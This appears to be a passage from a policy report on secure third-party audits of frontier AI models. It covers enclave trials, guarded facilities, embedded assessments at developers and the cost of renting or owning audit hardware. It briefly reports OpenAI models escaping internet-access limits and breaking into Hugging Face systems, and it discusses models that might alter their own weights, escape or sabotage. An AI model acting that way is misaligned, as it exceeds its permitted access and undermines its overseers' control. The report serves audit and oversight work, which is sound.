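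The audited model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family and had made it generally available in July 2025. The audit therefore could not affect Google's decision to release the model, but Google still had to protect its secret weights.

Two organisations ran tests. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, which keeps some prompts in reserve to replace those already in use. No model had processed the prompts AVERI received, which covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore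 AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Google sent the uncompressed weights into an enclave with an Intel processor and a single H100. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. AVERI therefore saw more than the single score that Schnabl and colleagues' protocol releases. OpenMined says Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

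Trask and colleagues worry about accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. They cite a 2024 study of 31 language models by Xu and colleagues, which they read as strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of them. MINT Research checked the study's abstract and found a reference to "substantial instances" of misuse, but no such fraction. The study concerns mathematical reasoning and does not show that private questions sent to a developer during an audit end up in training, but it does suggest why an auditor might want more than a contract to protect those questions.

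The public learned very little about how Gemini performed. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale numbers. Trask and colleagues do not publish scores, the number of prompts, the running time or the cost. They also do not describe a public log like the one Schnabl and colleagues used, so a customer cannot confirm that the model in the enclave was the one Google sells. An auditor could use the trial as a guide to arranging a similar test, but not to estimate how long to rent the machine.

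MINT Research quotes a reply in which Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI developers but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

### When the developer also runs the cloud

Google Cloud says its Confidential Space product, which hosted the Gemini trial, protects data "from all parties involved". The company's suggested uses include joint data analysis, in which two customers share a machine and Google is not a party. In the Gemini trial, however, Google was one of the two parties. The roles were different in the two earlier trials.

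| Trial | Owner of the model | Cloud company | Maker of the enclave hardware | Who checks the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | Anthropic, with GPT-2 as a stand-in | Microsoft | AMD and NVIDIA | Microsoft and NVIDIA |
| Attestable Audits | None with a secret, as the model was open | Amazon | Amazon | Auditor and developer, using Amazon's public key |
| Double Blind Evals | Google | Google | Intel and NVIDIA | Google |

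These roles matter because an enclave cannot protect an auditor if the cloud company and the chip maker work together. If the enclave is on another company's cloud, a developer that wants to read the auditor's questions needs help from both, unless it can break the hardware. If the developer owns the cloud, it needs only the chip maker's help.

In the Gemini trial, Google's own services attested to the enclave, so Google could in principle have started different software and reported the expected hashes. AVERI could neither rebuild the operating system nor read all of the model's code to check. Google also controls physical access to the servers and the software beneath the enclave, both of which an attacker needs for the most powerful of the physical attacks described earlier.

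Nobody has suggested that Google did any of this, and the enclave did protect AVERI against carelessness. When an auditor sends prompts through a developer's ordinary interface, someone could later add the logs to a training set without knowing what they contain. Google's staff would probably have had to tamper with the enclave deliberately to get AVERI's prompts out.

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report, which the three of them co-wrote, says more cautiously that Google's part in the checking increases the trust an auditor must place in Google. This matters most for the tests that Isaac and colleagues think will benefit most from the method, such as cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. If a government keeps its questions secret because they reveal what it knows about attacks, it may not want to depend on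 the developer's own checking service.

Google took much less risk than AVERI, which sent irreplaceable questions to a computer owned by the company it was testing. Google's model weights stayed in its own cloud, where it already had to protect them.

The overlap extends to the people who designed and reported the trial. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Andrew Trask, the lead author, lists both Google and OpenMined, whose software checks the hidden code and manages each side's approval. OpenMined also names Google among its early funders, though it credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with supporting the work up to and including this trial. The findings may still be right, but someone outside the project should repeat the trial before auditors rely on it for a model whose developer has more to lose.

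Auditors could remove the weakest link by checking the chip maker's signature themselves or asking an independent organisation to do it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone can run such a service. Google could also publish an operating system that outsiders can rebuild. Trask and colleagues say future work will revisit both problems.

Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would separate the roles more fully. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop AI models, so a developer might have to send its weights to a competitor's data center. Changing cloud companies also does not always separate the hardware maker from the operator. Amazon designs the enclaves it rents out, so Schnabl and colleagues had to trust it in both roles. They suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This would make the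 score harder to fake but the questions and weights less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose both.

### Brain scans from many hospitals

Medical AI has the same problem in reverse, because the test data belongs to patients. MLCommons runs MedPerf, a platform that lets hospitals test a model on their own scans without sending the scans elsewhere. But the hospital has to run the model on its own machines, and the model's owner may not want to hand over a copy.

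Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has since tested encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's Confidential Space. IT Brief New Zealand describes a set-up much like the Gemini one, with H100 GPUs and Intel processors. The system releases patient data only after an attestation. Researchers are already using it in a study of brain tumours to check models on private brain scans from institutions in several countries. Google has less reason to look at the model or the scans than it had in the Gemini trial if it owns neither.

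These projects also involve far more parties than an audit of a language model. According to MLCommons, 51 institutions had joined the second round of the tumour study by August 2024. That figure covers institutions that had registered data on MedPerf, whether or not they have sent scans to an enclave. A project of that size would need the model's owner and 51 hospitals to approve the same code, whereas AVERI and Google needed only two approvals. The work becomes manageable if the hospitals all accept one standard program and reuse it for the next model.

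### Agreement takes longer than computation

Two years after the first pilot, Trask and colleagues still identify the main bottleneck as the "procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review". They don't say how many hours this took for Gemini, so the 2024 call remains the only measurement. People spent nearly 27 minutes of that call writing and approving the computation. If encryption slows a GPU by 5%, as NVIDIA claims, a test would have to run for about nine hours before encryption added that much time.

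The delay matters least when an auditor has a fixed list of questions and needs approval only once. In many audits, however, the auditor writes new tests to follow up suspicions raised by the first answers. New questions may fit into a program that both sides have already approved, but new analysis code needs another review. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, ten such changes would require both organisations to spend four and a half hours on a call, and reviewers would surely read the code more slowly if real weights were at risk.

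None of the three language-model trials tested white-box access. The auditors sent prompts and graded replies, which they could have done through an ordinary interface if they had been willing to show the developer their questions. The trials support using enclaves to protect questions, but don't show whether a developer would let an outsider's code examine a model's internal activity inside an enclave. None of the reports describes a hired attacker trying to steal the questions or the weights.

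The models were also small. GPT-2, the compressed Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each ran on one machine with at most one GPU, while Trask and colleagues note that the largest models now exceed trillions of parameters. They name encrypted clusters of many GPUs as their next step. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had warned in 2024 that such clusters create a new risk of leaks, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model's design.

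Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help audit models that are good at hacking. They write that if a model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hashes would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop. They have not tested this. The enclave they describe hashes each layer of software as it loads, so the system would also need to keep measuring itself throughout the audit, or a later change in memory could go unnoticed.

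## What is a dedicated secure facility, and whose premises should it stand on?

A dedicated secure facility protects an audit from people who could otherwise physically access the server. Intel and AMD say their enclaves do not provide this protection. Governments have long used guarded rooms for secret documents, and the American term for one is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Apollo Research has raised the idea of using a SCIF to prevent theft during white-box audits.

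The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies, has published a detailed security design for AI, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This first draft was written for developers' own data centres, so auditors would have to adapt parts of it.

### The parts of a secure facility

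| Part | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded room | Guards, alarms, paired doors that admit one person at a time, and metal shielding | Intruders reaching the hardware, or picking up its electromagnetic signals from outside |
| Vetted staff | Background checks that go deeper as access increases, and two people present for critical work | One bribed, threatened or careless employee acting alone |
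| Isolated network | No connection to the internet or to office computers, known as an air gap | Remote break-ins, and secrets leaving over the network |
| Controlled removable media | Staff register and encrypt every drive, and leave phones outside | Unrecorded copies, and malicious software on a stray drive |
| Logging | Doors and machines record who did what, in files that people in the room cannot alter | Undetected misuse, and disputes that nobody can settle |
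| Exit review | A reviewer examines every file before it leaves | Weights or questions hidden among the results |
| Destruction of data | Staff destroy the keys and wipe or shred the drives in front of witnesses | Theft of leftover copies after the audit |

Thiergart and colleagues keep the weights in a smaller isolated zone inside the facility's network. They call it a "Weight Enclave", but it is a set of machines in one building, not the chip-level enclave described earlier. Only tested and signed code may run there, and the hardware limits how fast data can leave.

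This limit protects model weights because they are large. Sending S bytes over a line that carries B bits per second takes 8S/B seconds. At a million bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to send, which gives the guards time to notice. The internal activity behind 10,000 tokens, at the 1.28 megabytes per token calculated earlier, would take more than a day, so an auditor would have to analyse it inside. But 500 test questions of 500 bytes each would take only two seconds.

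IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that nobody can memorise weights of this size or pass them on by word of mouth. A technician can, however, memorise a test question after glancing at a screen. The speed limit therefore protects the developer's weights far better than the auditor's test questions. To protect the questions, the auditor depends on vetting and on keeping other people away from the screens.

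### One audit, from delivery to report

Suppose an auditor wants to ask an unreleased model 500 secret questions about biological weapons and study its internal activity as it answers. The audit might run as follows.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on who may enter, which software may run, what kinds of results may leave and who will review them.
2. Facility staff wipe the machines, install the agreed software and disconnect every outside network.
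3. The developer sends the encrypted weights on a drive and holds back the key until staff confirm that the drive has arrived with its seal intact. Staff compare the files' hash with the one the developer recorded. The auditor delivers its questions in the same way.
4. Staff check all incoming files for malicious software on a separate machine before copying them across.
5. The auditor's team works in the room, always in pairs. It runs the questions, reads the transcripts and writes further tests.
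6. The auditor asks to take out its scores, charts and notes, and the reviewer releases or refuses each file.
7. The auditor drafts its report, and the developer checks the draft for secrets.
8. Staff destroy the keys and drives and give both sides a signed record.

Destruction comes last because the auditor may need the transcripts to answer the developer's objections to the draft.

An auditor working inside the facility can avoid some of the delay that slowed the confidential-cloud trials. If the facility controls only what leaves, the auditor can read a suspicious answer and write a follow-up test within minutes. But under Thiergart and colleagues' stricter rules, the facility would have to test and sign any new analysis code that touches the weights, and the delay would return.

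Their rules for incoming data would cause a different problem. They want automated screening and human review of everything from outside, to catch jailbreaks and other attacks on a model. An auditor's questions may include such attacks. The screening software would reject them, and a human reviewer employed by the developer would read them. An audit facility would need to exempt the questions or use a reviewer who works for neither the developer nor the auditor.

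The exit review raises the same difficulty, because a developer's employee who searches transcripts for stolen weights will also see the questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Both sides would then need to trust that system to omit secrets but include any problems.

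A developer that checks the draft report can also end up controlling its conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive details. The auditor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a removal affects the conclusions. Practice is looser. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

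### How strong the protection has to be

How secure each part needs to be depends on who might attack it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
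| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An amateur attacker (SL1) could afford the equipment used in the TEE.fail attack on enclaves, but would lack the skill to carry it out and a way to reach the server. Attackers at the higher levels have the skill, so the room and its staff must keep them from reaching the server.

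Thiergart and colleagues' March 2026 draft concentrates on the parts of SL5 that take years to prepare. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft follows American government rules for building SCIFs. Any link between two sites needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Staff are vetted in five tiers. Only the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

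Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these measures are enough. They ask whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state. If the link can't be secured, developers would have to deliver large files on physical drives, which suits a single audit better than training a model across several sites.

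The draft also leaves out measures designed specifically for models that try to escape or sabotage their developer's work. An audit facility has to expect such behaviour. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An air gap would have left the models no internet connection to use.

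Standards for AI data centres are still being prepared. NIST (2026) scheduled workshop talks in July on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic leaks unless the site handles classified work.

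An audit does not always need SL5. The facility should be as secure as the developer's own data centre, because a weaker one would become the easiest place to steal the weights, and a much stronger one would delay the audit while thieves targeted the data centre instead. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, warns against letting security concerns get in the way of safety-critical tests.

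### On the auditor's premises

An auditor with its own facility keeps its questions on its own machines and can work without the developer watching, but the developer has to send a complete copy of its weights and rely on the auditor's guards, vetting and honesty. The developer can watch the auditor shred the drives but cannot prove that nobody copied the weights first.

Small auditors would find it hard to earn this trust. An auditor with a dozen employees might struggle to have two vetted people in the room at all times. If it audits several developers, it also has to keep their weights separate and convince each developer that it does.

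The auditor also sees only what the developer delivers. It can test a finished model thoroughly, but from its own building it cannot watch a training run, check how the developer supervises the AI agents that work on its internal systems, or tell whether customers are using the same model.

### On the developer's premises

So far, developers have been more willing to let auditors work on their premises than to let model weights leave them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning an audit in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices.

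METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Even on site, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

After signing the White House accord, OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

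| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after training, and how to improve them |
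| Goodfire | Models during training runs, to find faults and check alignment |

OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo Research will also see behaviours that OpenAI has flagged and records of how it intervened. Goodfire will publish its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

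Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for access and reporting.

In both cases the auditors work on the developer's systems, so the developer controls the machines, the user accounts and the logs. It can see which files an auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects. This may do little harm when the auditor studies records that the developer already holds, as most of OpenAI's assessors will. It would matter much more if an auditor loaded secret test questions onto the same machines.

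Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their secrets by supervising auditors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take home and restricting where they work afterwards. But supervision also lets the developer see more of the auditors' methods. To protect auditors' independence, Charnock and colleagues want them to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to be given a reason for every refusal. They also want continuous assessments, public reports at least every quarter, and a way to raise serious concerns with the board.

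The main argument for working on site is that some risks exist only in the developer's live systems. METR, for example, could not have tested Anthropic's monitoring with only a copy of the weights. Auditors who examine these risks need to work in the developer's building, or at least have remote access like an employee's, even if they would rather run their secret tests elsewhere.

### On neutral ground

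A third party can host the machines when the developer and the test's owner don't trust each other. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, describes such an arrangement. The developer trusts the host to keep its weights secret, and the test's owner trusts it to keep the questions out of training data, so a dishonest host could betray both.

NIST (2026) started a programme in July that tests volunteers' AI models on unpublished data in an isolated environment, and describes itself as a neutral third party. It supplies the data, the scoring and the machines. A private auditor with its own questions would need a different service, in which the host provides only a guarded room.

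Public bodies also need enough experts. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency, ENISA, is testing two models with serious hacking abilities, and calls this a demanding job for a small organisation.

A neutral site that serves several developers would hold several sets of weights, making it a more valuable target than a room used by one auditor. A government hosting the site might also want a model's hacking skills for itself, which would give a foreign developer reason to worry. The site could reduce both dangers by destroying each set of weights before the next arrives.

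### The Huawei centre in Britain

For a decade, Britain had a facility that combined these arrangements. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, sold to British network operators, and the government wanted to know whether its products were safe. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearance and inspected the company's confidential source code.

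In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to Huawei's employees checking Huawei. The government's National Security Adviser reviewed the centre and kept Huawei as the employer, but gave the intelligence agency GCHQ a leading role in choosing the senior staff. An oversight board followed in 2014, with a senior GCHQ official as chair, a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and other members from government and the network operators. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre worked independently of Huawei's headquarters.

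The board criticised Huawei even though the company paid for the centre. In its 2018 report, the board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. One reason was that Huawei's builds were not reliably reproducible, so the inspectors could not show that Huawei had compiled the products in British networks from the source code they had read. In 2019 the board reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. It blamed the defects on poor engineering, and British officials did not attribute them to Chinese state interference.

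Cleared staff, a secure building and years of access had therefore not settled whether the inspectors were examining the real product. AI auditors can answer part of that question more easily by comparing a hash of the weights they examine with a hash from the machines that serve customers, though they need an attestation or a visit to get the second hash. The product also includes safety filters and standing instructions, which a developer can change without touching the weights.

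The centre's example supports separating who pays for a facility from who oversees it. Huawei funded the centre, but the board still published damaging findings, probably because a government official chaired it and the operators needed the government's consent. The assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic work under voluntary arrangements and have no similar government backing.

### Enclave hardware inside a guarded site

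Enclaves and guarded rooms can make up for each other's weaknesses, but the guards work for the host, and the host's staff could still attack the chip. An audit could reduce this risk by adapting the two-person rule, so that nobody may approach the server unless someone from each side is present.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a three-part design for white-box audits. Enclave hardware runs the model. A standard interface gives the auditor signals from inside the model without revealing the raw weights. A controlled exit limits what the auditor can take away.

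The paper sets out three layouts for this design, which divide trust differently among the parties so that as many developers as possible will take part. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use. The interface is still a design that needs to be built and tested, and the paper recommends a small pilot facility.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried a similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that it ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs in confidential mode. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform used in the trial. Pour Demain used a tool from the UK AISI that copies out a model's internal activity layer by layer. Encryption slowed the model by 33.4% with the tool and by 6.7% without it.

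The volume of copied data explains little of the difference. Generating one token takes hundreds of instructions, which the software normally records once and then replays with a single command from the processor to the GPU. The tool cannot work during a replay, so it switches the recording off. The processor then sends each instruction separately, and the encrypted link delays every message. In a second set of timings, with the recording off and the tool not in use, the slowdown from encryption was 33.1%, almost as much as in the GLM-5.1 test.

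The same timings show a larger slowdown from switching off the recording, which made the model about 3.6 times slower without any encryption. An auditor would therefore save more time by using a tool that leaves most of the recording on than by giving up the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think such a tool is possible.

Thiergart and colleagues are more critical of the hardware than the ICML paper is, because they assess it against SL5 attackers. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100 family, still depend on the main processor's enclave to isolate their memory and check their code. Current chips also cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to smuggle data out, so approving each operation separately is not enough. Better chips will take years to develop, and until then a facility must rely on its exit review and its limit on outgoing data to stop leaks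 that the hardware does not prevent.

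## What does each option cost, and when is owning cheaper?

An auditor that rents machines pays for the hours it keeps them switched on, while one that owns them pays for the server, room and staff even when there is no audit, so an idle year costs almost as much as a busy one. Owning is therefore cheaper only above a certain level of utilisation, the share of hours in a year that a machine spends doing useful work.

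| Cost | Renting | Owning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | An hourly price per GPU | Servers and network equipment, to replace after about five years |
| Confidentiality | A surcharge on some clouds, and slower work | A secure room, and slower work if the owner also uses enclaves |
| Storage and data transfer | Charges by volume and time | Drives, and staff time to carry and destroy them |
| Power, hosting and maintenance | Part of the hourly price | Separate bills |
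| Staff | People to set up and check the enclave | The same people, plus administrators and guards |
| Idle time | Costs money only while the machine is on | Costs money all year |

Most prices below are for NVIDIA's H100, the GPU used in both the 2024 pilot and the Gemini trial. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype showed that processor enclaves without a GPU cost less per hour but far more per token.

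### Renting a confidential GPU

Microsoft Azure rents out a confidential machine with one H100. CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, which tracks Azure's list prices, listed it at $6.98 an hour in the region East US 2 in late 2026, and at $7.89 in Central US and South Central US. CloudPrice's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* lists the ordinary version at the same price in East US 2, so Microsoft adds no surcharge for confidentiality there. But it offers the confidential machine in only four regions, compared with 28 for the ordinary one.

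The fourth region appears to be West Europe, where Cloud Mercato lists a price of $10.74. That almost certainly includes a Windows licence, and an auditor using Linux would pay $8.90. CloudPrice lists both prices for an unnamed region, and Cloud Mercato's one-year rate for West Europe is exactly 25% below $8.90, the same discount as in the other regions.

Google charges separately for confidential computing. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists about $0.98 an hour for each H100, plus small amounts for processors and memory, which comes to $1.10 an hour for a one-GPU machine. Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price* (2026) put the machine itself at $10.92 an hour in April 2026, so the total is about $12.02, or 72% more than on Azure in East US 2. A spot machine, which Google can take back at short notice, would cost about $10.65 an hour, including its lower surcharge. If Google took it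 back during a test, the auditor and the developer would have to check a new attestation and send everything again.

Auditors who don't need an enclave can pay much less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. Nebius, an AI cloud company, raised its H100 price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon sells prepaid blocks of eight linked H100s for $47.76 an hour, or $5.97 per GPU, according to an October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

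| H100 rental | Price per GPU-hour | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, East US 2 | $6.98 | Yes |
| Azure, Central US and South Central US | $7.89 | Yes |
| Azure, West Europe, Linux | $8.90 | Yes |
| Google, Iowa, with surcharge | $12.02 | Yes |
| Amazon, prepaid block of eight | $5.97 | No |
| Nebius | $4.50 | No |
| Median advertised price | $3.53 | No |
| Index of actual deals | $2.74 | No |

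Enclaves also raise the cost indirectly by slowing the work. If a GPU rents for p per hour and an enclave cuts its output by a fraction s, work that would take an hour without the enclave costs p / (1 − s). *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured a drop of 17.7% for one open model and 21.1% for another, far above the 5% that NVIDIA claimed. Those drops would raise Azure's effective price from $6.98 to $8.48 or $8.85. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by the vendor Confidential.ai, reports a loss on NVIDIA's newer B200 of only 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% with standard settings. It attributes the larger loss to avoidable settings. An auditor that owns its GPUs loses the same speed if it uses enclaves, and can avoid the loss only by relying on the guarded room alone.

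Cloud companies bill for every hour a machine is on, even when it is idle. Eight Azure machines left on for five days while lawyers settle the terms of an audit would cost about $6,700.

Storage costs little in comparison. Encrypting one kind of Google disk in this way would add about $11 to the ordinary cost of storing a one-terabyte model for three weeks, plus small charges for disk speed. Transcripts are small, so transferring them also costs little. But an auditor that wants to export a model's internal activity should check the transfer price first, because a million tokens could produce more than a terabyte of data at the rate calculated earlier.

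### Buying and housing a server

A new server with eight H100s cost $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, which compiles figures from other companies' price guides. A server with the newer H200 cost $320,000 to $420,000, according to the same guides.

Public contracts show what some buyers agreed to pay. NIST ordered four servers with NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs for $2,189,867 in August 2026, or about $547,000 each, according to HigherGov's record of the order, *NNG15SD72B-1333ND26FNB770200* (2026). In June, a US Air Force laboratory bought two H200 servers for $485,455, or about $243,000 each, according to GovContractFinder's *NVIDIA DGX H200 Systems* (2026). That is less than the price of a new H100 server, but the two had already been used as demonstration units, according to *High-Performance AI Server Supply (NVIDIA DGX H200)* (2026).

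*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how cloud companies bill for AI reasoning, includes a method that auditors can use to convert a purchase price into a yearly cost. It starts with a $285,000 server, adds 18% for network and storage equipment, and spreads the $336,300 total over five years at 9.33% interest, which comes to about $87,200 a year. Operations add 3.5% of the capital, or about $11,800 a year.

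The server also needs space, power and cooling, which a commercial data centre sells by the kilowatt. *Who Pays for Thinking?* assumes $150 per kilowatt a month, before electricity, but only very large tenants pay so little. Tenants with 250 to 500 kilowatts paid $196.25 in late 2025, according to an earlier edition of CBRE's *State of the Market*. For tenants that need less than 250 kilowatts, Batson's *North America Data Center Report* (2026), written for the property company JLL, gives an average of $334, including electricity. An eight-GPU server takes up about 11 kilowatts of capacity, so a small auditor would pay roughly $45,000 a year.

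Hosting prices are still rising because almost no space is available. CBRE's *State of the Market* for the first half of 2026 puts vacancy in the main American markets at a record low of 1.4%. It also reports that more landlords now use "take or pay" clauses, under which tenants pay for 60% to 85% of their reserved power even if they use less. An auditor with such a contract would save little money on electricity by turning its server off between audits.

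The server therefore costs about $144,000 a year, or $18,000 per GPU, in an ordinary commercial data centre. Anyone with physical access could still attempt the attacks on enclave memory described earlier, so some auditors will want a private room for the server.

US prices for secure government rooms (SCIFs) are a rough guide to the cost of building a secure room for AI audits, though an audit may not need every feature of a SCIF. Plante Moran (2026), an advisory firm, estimates about $500 per square foot for large rooms and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development gives an average range of $350 to $1,000. For illustration, a 300-square-foot room used for ten years would cost $300,000 to build at $1,000 per square foot, or $30,000 a year without interest.

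There seems to be no public figure for the cost of running a guarded room for AI audits. Guards are likely to be the largest expense. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or sickness. Thiergart and colleagues' two-person rule would add hours.

An auditor with its own room does not pay a data centre for hosting, but its server, equipment, operations and room would cost about $129,000 a year before staff, cooling and electricity. The examples below use illustrative totals of $200,000 and $400,000 a year for eight GPUs. The lower total leaves $71,000 for everything else, perhaps enough for one employee and an alarm company. The higher total leaves $271,000, which would pay for the single guard post if each guard cost about $64,000 a year.

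### The break-even point

Let p be the rental price per GPU-hour, h the hours of use per GPU in a year, F the yearly fixed cost of an owned GPU, and v its running cost per hour, which is mostly electricity. Then

- renting costs p × h a year;
- owning costs F + v × h a year.

The two are equal when p × h = F + v × h. Moving v × h to the left gives (p − v) × h = F, and so

h = F / (p − v).

A year has 8,760 hours, so the break-even utilisation is h / 8,760. If h is above 8,760, owning is never cheaper, because no machine can run that many hours in a year.

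At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a server with the power draw assumed in *Who Pays for Thinking?* costs about $0.21 per GPU-hour, so v = $0.20 is a fair round figure. With F = $25,000 and Azure's price of $6.98, h = 25,000 / (6.98 − 0.20), or about 3,690 hours. The auditor would have to use the GPU for 42% of the year before owning became cheaper.

| Rental price per GPU-hour | Server in a commercial data centre (F = $18,000, v = 0) | Lightly staffed secure room (F = $25,000, v = $0.20) | Room with a constant guard (F = $50,000, v = $0.20) |
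|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00, close to an ordinary rental | 68% | Never | Never |
| $6.98, Azure in East US 2 | 29% | 42% | 84% |
| $8.90, Azure in West Europe | 23% | 33% | 66% |
| $10.74, the same with Windows | 19% | 27% | 54% |
| $12.02, Google in Iowa | 17% | 24% | 48% |

Running costs are zero for the commercial data centre because JLL's average already includes electricity.

The cost of guarding the room affects the result about as much as the choice of cloud. Doubling F doubles the break-even utilisation, and moving from Azure in East US 2 to Google cuts it by a little over 40%. The row for ordinary rentals shows that secure rooms compete on cost only because confidential machines are expensive. If confidential machines became as cheap as ordinary ones, an auditor would need a reason other than cost to build a room.

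An auditor that relies on its guards and leaves enclave mode off gains some speed. If enclaves slow the rented machine by the 17.7% to 21.1% measured on the H100, the break-even for the lightly staffed room in East US 2 falls from 42% to about 33% or 34%. Without enclave mode, the developer would have to trust the auditor's administrators with its weights.

Newer GPUs cost more both to buy and to rent. By the method above, an eight-GPU B300 server at the price NIST paid would cost about $190,000 a year before hosting and guards. Nebius now charges $9.50 an hour for each ordinary B300, so owning the server would cost more than renting if it were used less than 29% of the time, and hosting would raise that threshold.

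### Four audits a year

Suppose a firm runs four audits a year, each using eight GPUs around the clock for three weeks. It needs 4 × 21 × 24 × 8 = 16,128 GPU-hours a year. Each GPU runs for 2,016 hours a year, or 23% utilisation.

| Option | Cost of four audits in one year |
|---|---|
| Azure, East US 2 | $113,000 |
| Azure, West Europe, Linux | $144,000 |
| Google, Iowa | $194,000 |
| Owned server in a commercial data centre | $144,000 |
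| Owned server in a lightly staffed secure room | $203,000 |
| Owned server in a room with a constant guard | $403,000 |

Renting from Azure in East US 2 is clearly the cheapest option for this firm. In Azure's West Europe region, renting costs the same as owning a server in a commercial data centre. If Google's were the only cloud the firm could use, perhaps because the developer insisted on it, buying a server could save about $50,000 a year.

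At the East US 2 price, an owned server in a commercial data centre would become cheaper with the sixth audit of the year. A server in the lightly staffed room would become cheaper with the eighth, and one in the constantly guarded room with the 15th, which is almost as many three-week audits as fit into a year.

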